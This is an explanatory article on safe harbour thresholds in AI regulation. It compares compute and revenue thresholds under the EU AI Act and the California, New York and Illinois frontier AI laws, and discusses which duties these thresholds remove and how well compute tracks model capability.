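# Safe harbour thresholds in AI evaluation and documentation requirements

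## What a safe harbour threshold is and what it replaces

A safe harbour threshold is a line that a rule-maker fixes in advance to decide which AI models need extra safety work. A model on the safe side of the line is exempt from specified duties without anyone having to judge its individual risk. The rule-maker may be a legislature, a regulator or a company writing its own policy. The duties mostly require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities and document the results. The alternative is case-by-case review, in which the developer, an outside evaluator or a regulator decides how much scrutiny each model needs.

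Regulators used thresholds long before they applied them to AI models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which begins ecological risk assessments by checking whether a contaminant's concentration has passed a set level and does a fuller study only if it has. In the EU, online platforms must assess the risks they pose to society once they reach 45 million monthly users.

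### Two models and one line

The usual measure for AI models is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for fractions. FLOP measures an amount of work, unlike FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler use the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or about a thousand for a year, if they never idled. Heim and Koessler put the cost of such a run at about $7 million, based on what they call a rather optimistic rental price and excluding staff and all computing outside the final run.

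Now suppose that the line stands at 10^25 FLOP, the figure above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Model A took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, half the threshold. Model B took 2 × 10^25, twice the threshold. Both developers owe the basic duties which the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists for every provider: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a published summary of the training content. Model B's developer must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. (The real EU line is only a presumption, which a developer can contest and which the Commission can look behind. The simple case treats it as final.)

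Nobody has examined what either model can do. "Safe" describes the legal position of Model A's developer and is not a finding about Model A. The developer could have worked out that position before training, because a company about to spend millions of dollars on chips estimates the compute beforehand.

### What the duties consist of

Evaluation duties require a developer to find out what its model can do. In a capability test, the developer gives the model tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a computer network, and scores the results. Red-teaming is less scripted. The term comes from computer security, where a red team has permission to attack an organisation's systems as an enemy would. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, note that AI researchers have broadened it to cover the search for a much wider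 set of flaws. *Article 55* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires state-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing that the developer must conduct and document.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can sign and use to demonstrate compliance, contains most of the detail. Signatories run lighter tests, often automated, at trigger points during development, which they may define by elapsed time, compute or stage of training. Before release they must do a full assessment, in which they identify the risks, analyse each one and decide whether the result is acceptable. If it is not, they must add safeguards and start again. They need not repeat earlier work that is still valid, but the full assessment is a large job, and it is the main thing that Model A's developer avoids.

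Outside evaluation supplements the developer's own testing, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. Evaluators need more access to the model than a customer has. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists what signatories should give them, including the model's internal activations, its written-out reasoning and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. They need that version because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests can look harmless to a tester who never gets past the refusals. The code exempts developers from using outside evaluators if they have already shown the model to be comparably safe, or if they have made reasonable efforts and cannot find an evaluator.

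Documentation duties require the developer to produce a record that others can check. The technical file describes the model and how the developer built it. According to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, an explanatory web page, a Model Report sets out the model's risks, the analysis, the safeguards and the outside evaluations, and the developer submits it before release and updates it as the risks change. A public summary describes the results and safeguards at a high level.

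Signatories must also keep a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company manages risk across its models, and review it at least every twelve months. Because the framework covers the whole company, a developer with one model above the threshold has to maintain it anyway. If its next model qualifies for the safe harbour, that developer is therefore spared less work than one with no models above the threshold.

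The two kinds of duty depend on each other. The tests provide most of the content of a Model Report, and people outside the company learn the results only through that report.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a fixed line a rule and a requirement that depends on individual judgement a standard. A speed limit is a rule, while an obligation to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), an economic analysis that remains the usual starting point, distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did.

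EU practice on AI has both a rule, the 10^25 threshold, and a standard, in the recitals to the code of practice. The standard is that the degree of scrutiny, and in particular the level of detail in documentation, should be proportionate to the systemic risk. The developer of Model B has to judge how much detail is proportionate, and the regulator may later disagree.

Kaplow's argument is about where the costs fall. A rule is expensive to write, since somebody has to study the subject and settle the answer in advance. A standard is expensive to use, since everyone subject to it has to work out what it means for them, and each adjudicator has to work it out again. Let W_r and W_s be the costs of writing the rule and the standard, and A_r and A_s the costs of applying each of them to one model. Over n models the rule is cheaper when

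W_r + n·A_r < W_s + n·A_s, that is, when n > (W_r − W_s) / (A_s − A_r).

As a hypothetical example, if a defensible threshold takes 300 staff-weeks more to settle than a general duty of care, and reviewing a model individually takes 20 staff-weeks more than checking its FLOP count, the threshold makes up the extra time at the fifteenth model. Only models that appear before the threshold has to be redrawn count towards the fifteen. Heim and Koessler report that the compute behind notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, a threshold set at today's frontier would be one-sixteenth of the frontier in two years. If it had to be redrawn then, all fifteen models would have to appear within those two years, a much stricter requirement than fifteen with no time limit.

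Rules have a second advantage besides reducing the work of review. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily check a rule against their own plans. A compute threshold suits this well because a developer who knows in advance that a training run will cross it can tighten security before the run starts, when there is not yet a valuable model to steal.

Kaplow also distinguishes whether a law-maker settles the content of a law in advance from how detailed that content is. A rule settled in advance can still draw fine distinctions. A threshold made of one number is the simplest kind of rule, and many of the mistakes that critics blame on its being fixed in advance come from its simplicity. A rule-maker who wants to reduce those mistakes can try a rule with several measurements before going back to individual review.

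### Whether AI models are many enough and alike enough

Whether Kaplow's condition is met depends on the models. It is easily met for small models and for fine-tuned versions, which are models trained a little further for a particular purpose, because both are numerous. Heim and Koessler expect a compute threshold to filter out most general-purpose models, which are highly unlikely to cause harm on the scale of a whole society. Developers and their customers also fine-tune models repeatedly, and Heim and Koessler judge that measuring and reporting afresh for every version would be extremely burdensome and would bring in many more firms. Reviewing all these models individually is hardly feasible, and most reviews would find nothing.

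*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study requested by the state's governor, names eight models from eight developers as examples of the most capable in March 2025. The list is illustrative, but it gives a sense of how few frontier models there are. Because there are so few, and their abilities change from one generation to the next, what a reviewer learns from one model applies only partly to another. The number of models above any fixed compute threshold will grow, though. The computing power that a dollar buys was doubling about every two years when Heim and Koessler wrote, so more and more firms can afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

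Likeness is the harder condition to meet, because models on the same side of a threshold have to be alike in risk, and compute is only indirectly related to risk. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, which is its error in predicting data. Lower loss tends to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean greater risk, but each of these links is loose. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can absorb an attack. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, still call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

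They propose using the rule to sort models and something closer to a standard for what comes after. Compute is used to pick out the models that deserve attention, and evaluations of those models then determine which safeguards they need. Bommasani and colleagues similarly call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", and they want policymakers to be able to replace the metric as well as the number. Under this design, the threshold removes individual review for Model A, while Model B is still reviewed, without an argument about whether it should be.

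### Two ways to be wrong

A line drawn on a crude proxy will put some models on the wrong side. Four outcomes are possible.

| | Model qualifies (safe side of the line) | Model fails to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk model | Correct: the developer skips work that would have found little | False alarm: the developer carries the full duties for no gain in safety |
| Dangerous model | Miss: the model reaches the public without the full duties | Correct: evaluators get a chance to find the danger |

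Heim and Koessler call these errors overinclusion, which a low compute threshold tends to produce, and underinclusion, which a high one tends to produce. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP lets Model B qualify for the safe harbour, which removes a false alarm if the model is harmless but creates a miss if it is dangerous. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other, and only a better measure can reduce both.

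False alarms are also easier to notice than misses. A developer who has to meet unnecessary requirements knows it, bears the compliance costs and will complain. A miss can go unnoticed for a long time because the model is exempt from the tests that would have exposed the danger. A rule-maker who responds only to complaints will therefore tend to make the threshold laxer.

None of this shows that individual review does better. Reviewers can also clear a dangerous model or delay a harmless one, particularly when the developer gives them little access. A threshold's errors and costs should be compared with those of the review that would otherwise take place, not those of a perfect reviewer.

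### Other meanings of "safe harbour"

In AI policy, "safe harbour" more often refers to protection for people who test models. Longpre and colleagues found that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibit independent evaluation of most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or appeal. They proposed that companies commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers who follow agreed disclosure rules from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would let those researchers keep their accounts.

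US law did not give researchers firm protection either. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* describes how the Copyright Office acknowledged the gap but granted no exemption, which left some research exposed to anti-hacking law and the ban on circumventing digital locks. Bommasani and colleagues also favour safe harbours for outside evaluators. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) support them in *Frontier AI Auditing* on condition that auditors follow established best practice, so that the protection does not create a gap in liability.

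This kind of safe harbour protects people who test models, whereas a safe harbour threshold exempts developers from having to test. If a dangerous model qualifies for the exemption and skips mandatory outside evaluation, independent researchers may be the only outsiders looking for its flaws, and they will look less hard if they could lose their accounts for it.

Regulators in other fields are also more lenient with firms that police themselves, and lawyers sometimes call this a safe harbour too. Under a policy dating from the 1990s, the Environmental Protection Agency can waive much of the penalty for a company that discovers its own violation, reports it promptly and corrects it. That company broke a duty it owed, whereas Model A's developer never owed the full duties.

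## Deciding which duties the threshold removes and with what legal effect

A rule-maker who has settled on a threshold next has to decide what a developer gains by being on the safe side of it. That depends on which duties fall away and on how firmly they do so. The main legal effects, from the strongest to the weakest, are these:

- The model is outside the law's scope, so none of the law's duties apply to it.
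- The model is within the scope, but its developer is exempt from certain named duties.
- The duties apply, and the law presumes that the developer has met them unless someone shows otherwise.
- The developer gets no relief from any duty, but has a defence to raise if somebody sues.

These effects also differ in which side bears the burden of proof, and so loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Evidence about a model's dangers often is inconclusive, and the developer holds most of it. A compute threshold narrows the dispute to a FLOP count, which is easier to prove than a risk, but one side still has to prove it.

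### Outside the law altogether

The AI Act's duties for model developers apply only to "general-purpose AI models", which must show significant generality and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A small company could not easily tell from this definition whether the Act covered its model, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a compute threshold. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on a large amount of data. The Commission first proposed a lower figure, but raised it because the known models between the two figures were research projects by academic groups and non-profits,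 which it did not think the Act should cover.

The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only an indication of whether a model is general-purpose. One of the Commission's examples is a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train, ten times the threshold, but falls outside the definition because it can only transcribe speech. A model below 10^23 can also fall inside the definition if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines do not bind anyone except, to some extent, the Commission, which says in them that it will always have to assess individual cases. A developer whose model took 10^22 FLOP to train can therefore predict fairly well how the Commission will act, but has no immunity. If the Commission did bring a case, it would presumably have to show that the model was general-purpose, since the duties depend on that and the Act contains no presumption at 10^23.

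American state law applies its threshold more rigidly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced models. The statute sets the threshold at more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and a developer who has never trained a model above it has no duties under the Act, however capable its models are. Model A (5 × 10^24 FLOP) and Model B (2 × 10^25) are both far below the threshold, although Model B would be subject to the full duties in Europe.

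Suppose that a third model, Model C, took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If California's attorney general sued its developer for ignoring the Act, the state would have to prove that the training run passed 10^26 FLOP, like any other element of the violation. The developer could not avoid liability by showing that Model C was harmless, nor could the state bring Model B under the Act by showing that it was dangerous. California's rule is therefore more certain than the EU's, but it gives no way to correct either kind of mistake in an individual case.

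New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, and Illinois' SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, follow California's template and use the same threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definitions and thresholds as closely tracking those of the other two states. A developer can therefore use one FLOP count to determine its position in all three. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

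### Companies that modify someone else's model

The AI Act does not specify when a company that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model becomes responsible for the result. The Commission says this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It again uses compute as the indicator. A modifier becomes a provider, the Act's term for whoever owes the duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

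For Model B, a third is about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that spends 10^22 FLOP adapting Model B to legal work uses less than one six-hundredth of that and owes none of the duties of a model provider, though it may owe others if it builds a product on the model. The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed amount because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. A fixed threshold would therefore cover modest changes to large models and miss drastic changes to small ones.

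Modifiers often do not know how much compute was used to train the original model. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold as the cutoff. That is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP when the original is a model with systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP otherwise. For Model B's modifiers, the substitute is about half the cutoff that would apply if they knew the real figure. For Model A's modifiers, it is about a fiftieth, because a third of Model A's real compute is 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A modifier who can get the figure from Model A's developer can therefore use about fifty times as much compute before reaching the cutoff.

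A modifier's duties after crossing the threshold depend on the original model. If the original carried no systemic risk, the modifier has to document only the modification and the new training data. If the original carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the full duties for such models. The original developer cannot use the one-third rule for its own later training, because the Commission treats that training as part of the same model's lifecycle.

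The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking". The criterion can also miss models that start just below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If a company trains a 9 × 10^24 FLOP model for another 2.9 × 10^24, the total of 1.19 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold. But the addition is less than a third of the original compute, so on the numbers alone nobody becomes the provider of the enlarged model. The Commission could still argue that the systemic risk had changed significantly, since the one-third figure is no more binding than the 10^23 one.

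SB 53 has no equivalent fraction. Its compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning that the developer applies to an existing model. It is therefore less clear which duties apply to a company that makes a small change to another company's frontier model.

### Exempt from named duties

Rule-makers use partial exemptions when they want some information from every developer but want only a few to do the expensive work. These exemptions are easiest to defend when what the threshold measures is also the reason for dropping the duty.

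Under the EU's open-source exemption, set out in the European Commission's *Article 53* (as amended to July 2026), the developer of an openly licensed model does not have to write the technical file for regulators or the documentation for companies that build on the model. To qualify, the developer must have published the model's weights (its trained parameters), its architecture and information on its use. Such a developer outside the EU also does not have to appoint a representative there. The reasoning is that publication already provides the transparency the documents are meant to provide. But publishing a model reveals little about its training data, so the copyright policy and the public summary of training content remain compulsory.

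The Commission reads the conditions strictly. A licence that allows only research use does not qualify, nor does one that requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. To qualify, the developer also may not charge for the model or host it exclusively on a site where users must pay or watch advertisements. The Act does not specify who must prove that the conditions are met, but a party claiming an exemption normally has to. Most of the evidence here is the licence itself, which is public.

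The exemption ends when the model becomes one with systemic risk. Crossing 10^25 FLOP therefore adds more duties for developers of open models than for developers of closed ones, because they take on the safety duties and the basic paperwork at the same time.

### Exemptions for company size

The American states use revenue as a second threshold. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for "large frontier developers", which the law firm ZwillGen summarises as those with annual gross revenues over $500 million. The statute also counts affiliates' revenue. If Model C's developer earns $300 million a year, it must still publish a transparency report when it releases the model. The report must give a contact address and the model's release date, supported languages, output types and intended uses. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state.

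A developer below the threshold does not have to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, or summaries of its risk assessments. California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford the paperwork, but not to what Model C can do. If a large technology group buys Model C's developer, the developer's duties grow although the model is the same. A start-up can also raise enough money from investors for a frontier training run well before it has much revenue. At the optimistic rental price that Heim and Koessler used, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million. California reduces this problem by requiring all frontier developers to report incidents, so the state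 has some chance of hearing about a dangerous model from a small company. The EU requires less, since a developer below 10^25 FLOP has no duty under the Act's model rules to report a serious incident.

Falling below the revenue threshold matters most in Illinois. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* identifies SB 315 as the first US law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual compliance audits by an independent third party. The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer earning $499 million avoids the audit, whereas in California the same developer avoids only having to write documents itself.

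The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744, amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026 to let small and medium-sized enterprises and "small mid-caps" use a simplified form for the technical documentation of high-risk AI systems. Small mid-caps are companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized firm but still have fewer than 750 staff and limited turnover or assets. The form must cover the same elements as a large company's documentation, and only the length and format differ. The outside bodies that certify some of these systems must accept the form. The company still bears the burden of showing that its system complies.

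This relief covers high-risk systems, meaning AI products for sensitive uses. It does not reduce the duties of general-purpose model developers, so a small firm that trained Model A would still have to write the ordinary technical file unless it qualified for the open-source exemption.

### The Article 6(3) exception and the record it requires

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk by default if it is intended for one of the sensitive uses listed in an annex, such as recruitment or credit scoring. The provider must manage the system's risks, document it and put it through a conformity assessment. The Omnibus postponed these duties for the listed uses until 2 December 2027.

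The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out an exception in its third paragraph. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, and the paragraph names four situations in which this applies:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
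- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

Software that finds duplicate job applications could qualify under the procedural heading. A tool that scores the applicants could not, because a system that uses people's personal data to evaluate them (profiling) is always high-risk.

No official checks the claim in advance. The provider assesses its own system, writes the assessment down before the product goes on sale, registers the system in an EU database and gives the record to a national authority on request. The provider must therefore give its reasons at the start, and an authority that disagrees has to find a fault in them. Article 6 does not make a system high-risk merely because the record is missing, but failing to write the record is a separate breach.

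This exception replaces a long file with a short one, but the short file still requires a case-by-case assessment, made by the provider, which has the most to gain from a favourable answer. The Omnibus kept both the record and the registration so that authorities and the public can find these systems, and reduced only the details providers must enter in the database. European Commission guidelines with worked examples would help providers judge borderline products. They were due by 2 February 2026, but the Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, an online checklist, still refers to them as a draft.

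Under Article 6(3), the authorities know that the system exists but have only its provider's opinion of the risk. The revenue test in SB 53 doesn't depend on the developer's opinion, but the state learns nothing about how a smaller developer assessed its model.

### Presumptions for and against the developer

The EU's 10^25 FLOP presumption puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model above the line has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The regulator has to establish only the compute. The developer can rebut the presumption through a set procedure, but owes the full duties while the Commission considers the argument. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has enforced these duties, with fines if necessary,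 since 2 August 2026, and the 10^25 figure is "currently under review".

The Act does not presume that models below the threshold lack high-impact capabilities. Article 51 covers any model with such capabilities, whatever its compute, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Model A's developer is therefore not exempt, but being below the threshold still helps it. The Commission would have to make the case for designation, and the new duties would begin only when it informed the developer of its decision. In contrast, a company whose model is above the threshold has these duties from the moment the model crossed it, even if the company fails to notify the Commission.

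The Commission also expects the developer to keep monitoring its compute closely after the first estimate, including after release. If Model A's developer trained it for a further 6 × 10^24 FLOP to improve its reasoning, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^25, and a notification would be due within two weeks.

Presumptions can also favour the developer, and these usually depend on what the company does rather than how large its model is. Article 53 grants a presumption of conformity to developers who follow a European harmonised standard, a technical specification that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. The presumption applies to a duty only to the extent that the standard covers it. To that extent, the regulator would have to show that a developer who had followed the standard was still in breach.

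Signing the Code of Practice gives developers slightly less legal protection than following a harmonised standard, because the Act attaches no presumption of conformity to the code and lets developers rely on it only until such a standard exists. (The code has its own threshold, which excuses developers from some work on a model if they show that it is similarly safe to one already accepted.) Developers who use neither have the heaviest burden, because they must devise their own measures and convince the Commission that those measures are adequate.

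Some laws go further and deem a developer compliant, and the regulator cannot rebut this as long as the conditions hold. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Similarly, SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal incident reporting rule, and a developer that declares it will follow that rule satisfies the state duty by meeting the federal one. Both laws still require the underlying work, but developers do not have to prove the same thing twice.

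### Protection in court

None of these effects protects a developer from a lawsuit by someone the model has harmed. The Commission states that its guidelines concern only the AI Act and do not apply to other EU laws, including those on liability. If Model A gave an attacker the means to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could still sue even though Model A was under 10^25 FLOP. American courts likewise tend to treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence, but not conclusive proof, that a company took reasonable care.

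A legislature that wants a threshold to have this effect has to say so in the statute. Ohio did this for data breaches in 2018. A business sued by a customer over a breach has a defence if it can prove that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. A legislature could instead presume that a qualifying company took reasonable care, which would make the injured person prove that it didn't. That would be much harder in a dispute over an AI model, because the injured person has no access to the company's tests.

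The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and certification would have helped developers in suits for personal injury or property damage. The governor signed SB 813 in September 2026. Descriptions of the 2025 bill are not a reliable guide to the signed Act, because legislators often remove liability provisions before a bill passes, and a certificate affects liability only if the Act says so. A developer should plan on having no protection until its lawyers find a clause in the Act that provides it.

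The argument for a defence based on certification is that it gives companies a reason to follow good practice even where no statute requires it. The argument against it is that injured people bear the losses when a certifier is lax. If certifiers compete for developers' fees, a developer would get the same legal protection from the cheapest certificate as from the most demanding one.

### Lines that an official draws

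A law can also leave the definition of covered models to an official's determination instead of setting a fixed line, as a US executive order of 2026 does. This is not a safe harbour threshold as the term is used here, because a developer cannot tell from its own records, before training starts, whether its model will be covered. The developer has to wait for a decision and, if it disagrees, persuade the official to change it. In Kaplow's terms, the order is closer to a standard than a rule. But an official can respond to a surprising model in weeks, without waiting for a legislature to amend a number, and can leave out a large model that plainly poses no danger.

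The arrangement suits a regime that covers a handful of developers who are all already talking to the government. It would work badly for the thousands of companies that fine-tune models and need to know which duties apply to them without having to ask. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) doesn't change this yet, because companies can't rely on a bill until it becomes law.

### The thresholds compared

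| Regime | Measure | Line | Duties removed on the safe side | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Training compute and type of output | 10^23 FLOP | All duties for general-purpose models | Outside the scope, but only as an indication; exceptions both ways |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Training compute | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Presumption against models above the line; none in favour of those below |
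| EU, open-source models | Licence, publication and absence of charges | All conditions met, and no systemic risk | Technical file, documentation for other companies, EU representative | Exemption from named duties |
| EU, modified models | Compute of the modification | One third of the original's compute | Model provider's duties for the modifier | Outside the scope, but only as an indication |
| EU, high-risk systems, Article 6(3) | Intended task | One of four situations, and no profiling | Requirements for high-risk systems | Exemption on the provider's own assessment; record and registration remain |
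| EU, smaller firms with high-risk systems | Company size | Small, medium-sized or small mid-cap | Full-length technical documentation | Same duty in a simplified form |
| California, New York, Illinois | Training compute | 10^26 FLOP | All duties in each act | Outside the scope |
| California, New York | Annual revenue | $500 million | Published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Exemption from named duties |
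| Illinois | Annual revenue | $500 million | Published safety framework; annual outside audit from 2028 | Exemption from named duties |
| US executive order | An official's determination | None fixed in advance | Depends on the determination | Nothing to rely on before the decision |

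## Choosing what to measure

Once a rule-maker knows which duties the threshold removes, it needs to choose a quantity to measure. Bommasani and colleagues advise starting from the purpose of the rule. A legislature that wants to spare start-ups can use headcount or revenue. One concerned about a particular misuse, such as cyberattacks, can use the model's test results on that task, and one worried that society will come to depend on a few models can use the number of people using each model.

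Purpose alone does not settle the choice, because the quantity closest to the risk is often one that nobody can measure in time. Actual harm is the extreme case. Nothing is better evidence that a model is dangerous, and nothing arrives later. A usable measure has to do reasonably well on five tests:

- The developer knows the figure before release, and preferably before training, while there is still time to prepare.
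- The figure is cheap to obtain, since a screen that costs as much as a full evaluation saves nothing.
- Outsiders can check it.
- The developer cannot easily change the figure without also changing the risk.
- The figure rises and falls with the risk.

Rule-makers can easily neglect outside checking. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier New York AI law on automated hiring tools, which let each employer decide whether it was covered. Most published nothing, and outsiders could not tell which employers were exempt and which were breaking the law.

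The first four rows of this table use ratings from Heim and Koessler (2024), who rated eleven measures on similar tests. The last three rows are inferences from how each measure works, because they did not rate those measures in this form.

| Measure | Known before release | Cheap | Checkable by outsiders | Hard to manipulate | Correlated with risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, even before training | High | High | High | Medium |
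| Effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) | Yes, but only after training | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium to high |
| Benchmark scores and other capability tests | Yes, but only after training | Medium | Medium | Low to medium | Medium to high |
| Number of users | Sometimes | High | Medium | High | High for some risks, low for others |
| Type of training data | Yes, even before training | High | Low, without access to the data | Medium | Depends on the field |
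| Developer's revenue or spending | Yes | High | High for audited revenue, lower for spending on AI | Medium | Low for revenue; little tested for spending on AI |
| Comparison with a known model | Yes, but only after training | Medium | Low to medium, as outsiders need access to both models | Low to medium | As good as the tests used and the earlier judgement of the known model |

### The case for compute as a first filter

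No measure in the table does well on everything, and those that are easier to obtain tend to be poorer guides to risk. Heim and Koessler would therefore let a crude measure trigger only duties that are fairly cheap and easy to reverse, and use a better measure for expensive or lasting ones. They would use compute mainly to select models for notification and testing, and base most decisions about safeguards on the test results. A few precautions, such as tighter security, could start at the compute threshold, provided the developer could drop them if the tests were reassuring.

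Compute suits the first step largely because a developer who uses less of it, with the same architecture and training algorithm, gets a weaker model. Other measures are easier to manipulate. Some architectures increase the number of parameters without making the model more capable, and a developer can prune parameters after training with little loss of capability. A developer can also choose which benchmarks to report.

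Outsiders can check how much compute a developer used without seeing its model, data or code. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has a record and can confirm the amount. This check is less useful when the developer owns its data centres, because no independent provider holds the record.

Heim and Koessler limit the argument for compute thresholds to risks that grow with scale. A small model can infringe copyright or leak personal data as easily as a large one, and whether a hiring tool discriminates depends on how an employer uses it. They conclude that most requirements in a full set of AI laws should not depend on compute.

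Bommasani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with less enthusiasm. They say that cost-based measures such as compute should not be used alone, and that compute thresholds, "if used at all", may work best as an easily applied initial filter. They object, among other things, that models for different media, such as text and video, need vastly different amounts of compute, so a single threshold can't apply to them equally, and that compute doesn't reflect how a developer distributes a model or who adopts it. More than 60 people and organisations commented on their draft. Some called compute thresholds necessary and others wanted a firmer rejection, but everyone who discussed them agreed that they had significant flaws.

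Even supporters of compute thresholds disagree about which compute to count. Training a large model starts with pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge amount of data. Post-training then refines it, for example by rewarding good answers. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. Fine-tuning, the main part of post-training at the time, usually took about 1% as much compute, and the largest share they knew of for a big model was 14%. They accepted that post-training could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, but thought rule-makers should allow for that when setting the threshold. The EU instead counts compute from every stage that enhances a model before release.

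### Whether compute still tracks capability

The compute used for post-training has since grown. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* (2025), an outside estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI, concluded that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was the more capable model. According to Epoch, OpenAI had concentrated on scaling up post-training, where it could get larger gains for less compute. A training-compute threshold set between the two models would have covered the weaker one and exempted the stronger.

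Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives a sense of how sharp this change was. Each earlier GPT release had been about a hundred times larger than the last, and GPT-5 would have needed around 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. The article also quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI thought its very large GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. This is one analyst's interpretation of what OpenAI thought, but it is consistent with that change.

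Epoch did not expect the drop to last. A year before GPT-6 came out, it forecast that OpenAI would learn to use much more compute in post-training and that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. If that happened, compute and capability would rise together again, but only when post-training was counted. A rule that followed Heim and Koessler's 2024 advice would leave out post-training, the stage that was growing.

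Heim has since changed his advice. With Erben, Negele and one other researcher, he co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. It proposes counting all computation that directly contributes to adjusting the released model's parameters, with specific exclusions. The researchers add that their recommendations "would likely have been different" if they had written a year earlier. The Commission published six studies by outside experts, including this one, in October 2025, but they do not represent its position.

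Models now also do more computing while people use them, which the training total leaves out even when it counts post-training. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 work through a problem at length before answering, so the same trained model can solve harder problems if it computes for longer. Model A's figure is 5 × 10^24 FLOP whether it answers in a second or works for an hour. Erben and colleagues list this extra computing among the reasons why the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, together with training on data that other models generate. Bommasani and colleagues add distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The small model's own training run can need little compute because somebody else has already done the compute-intensive part.

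Erben and colleagues still think compute is the best measure available before release. They suggest using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any one time, and advise against using it to track a fixed level of capability over the years. For this purpose, compute only has to rank models from the same period roughly correctly. It ranked GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 in the wrong order, but a list of twenty would probably have included both.

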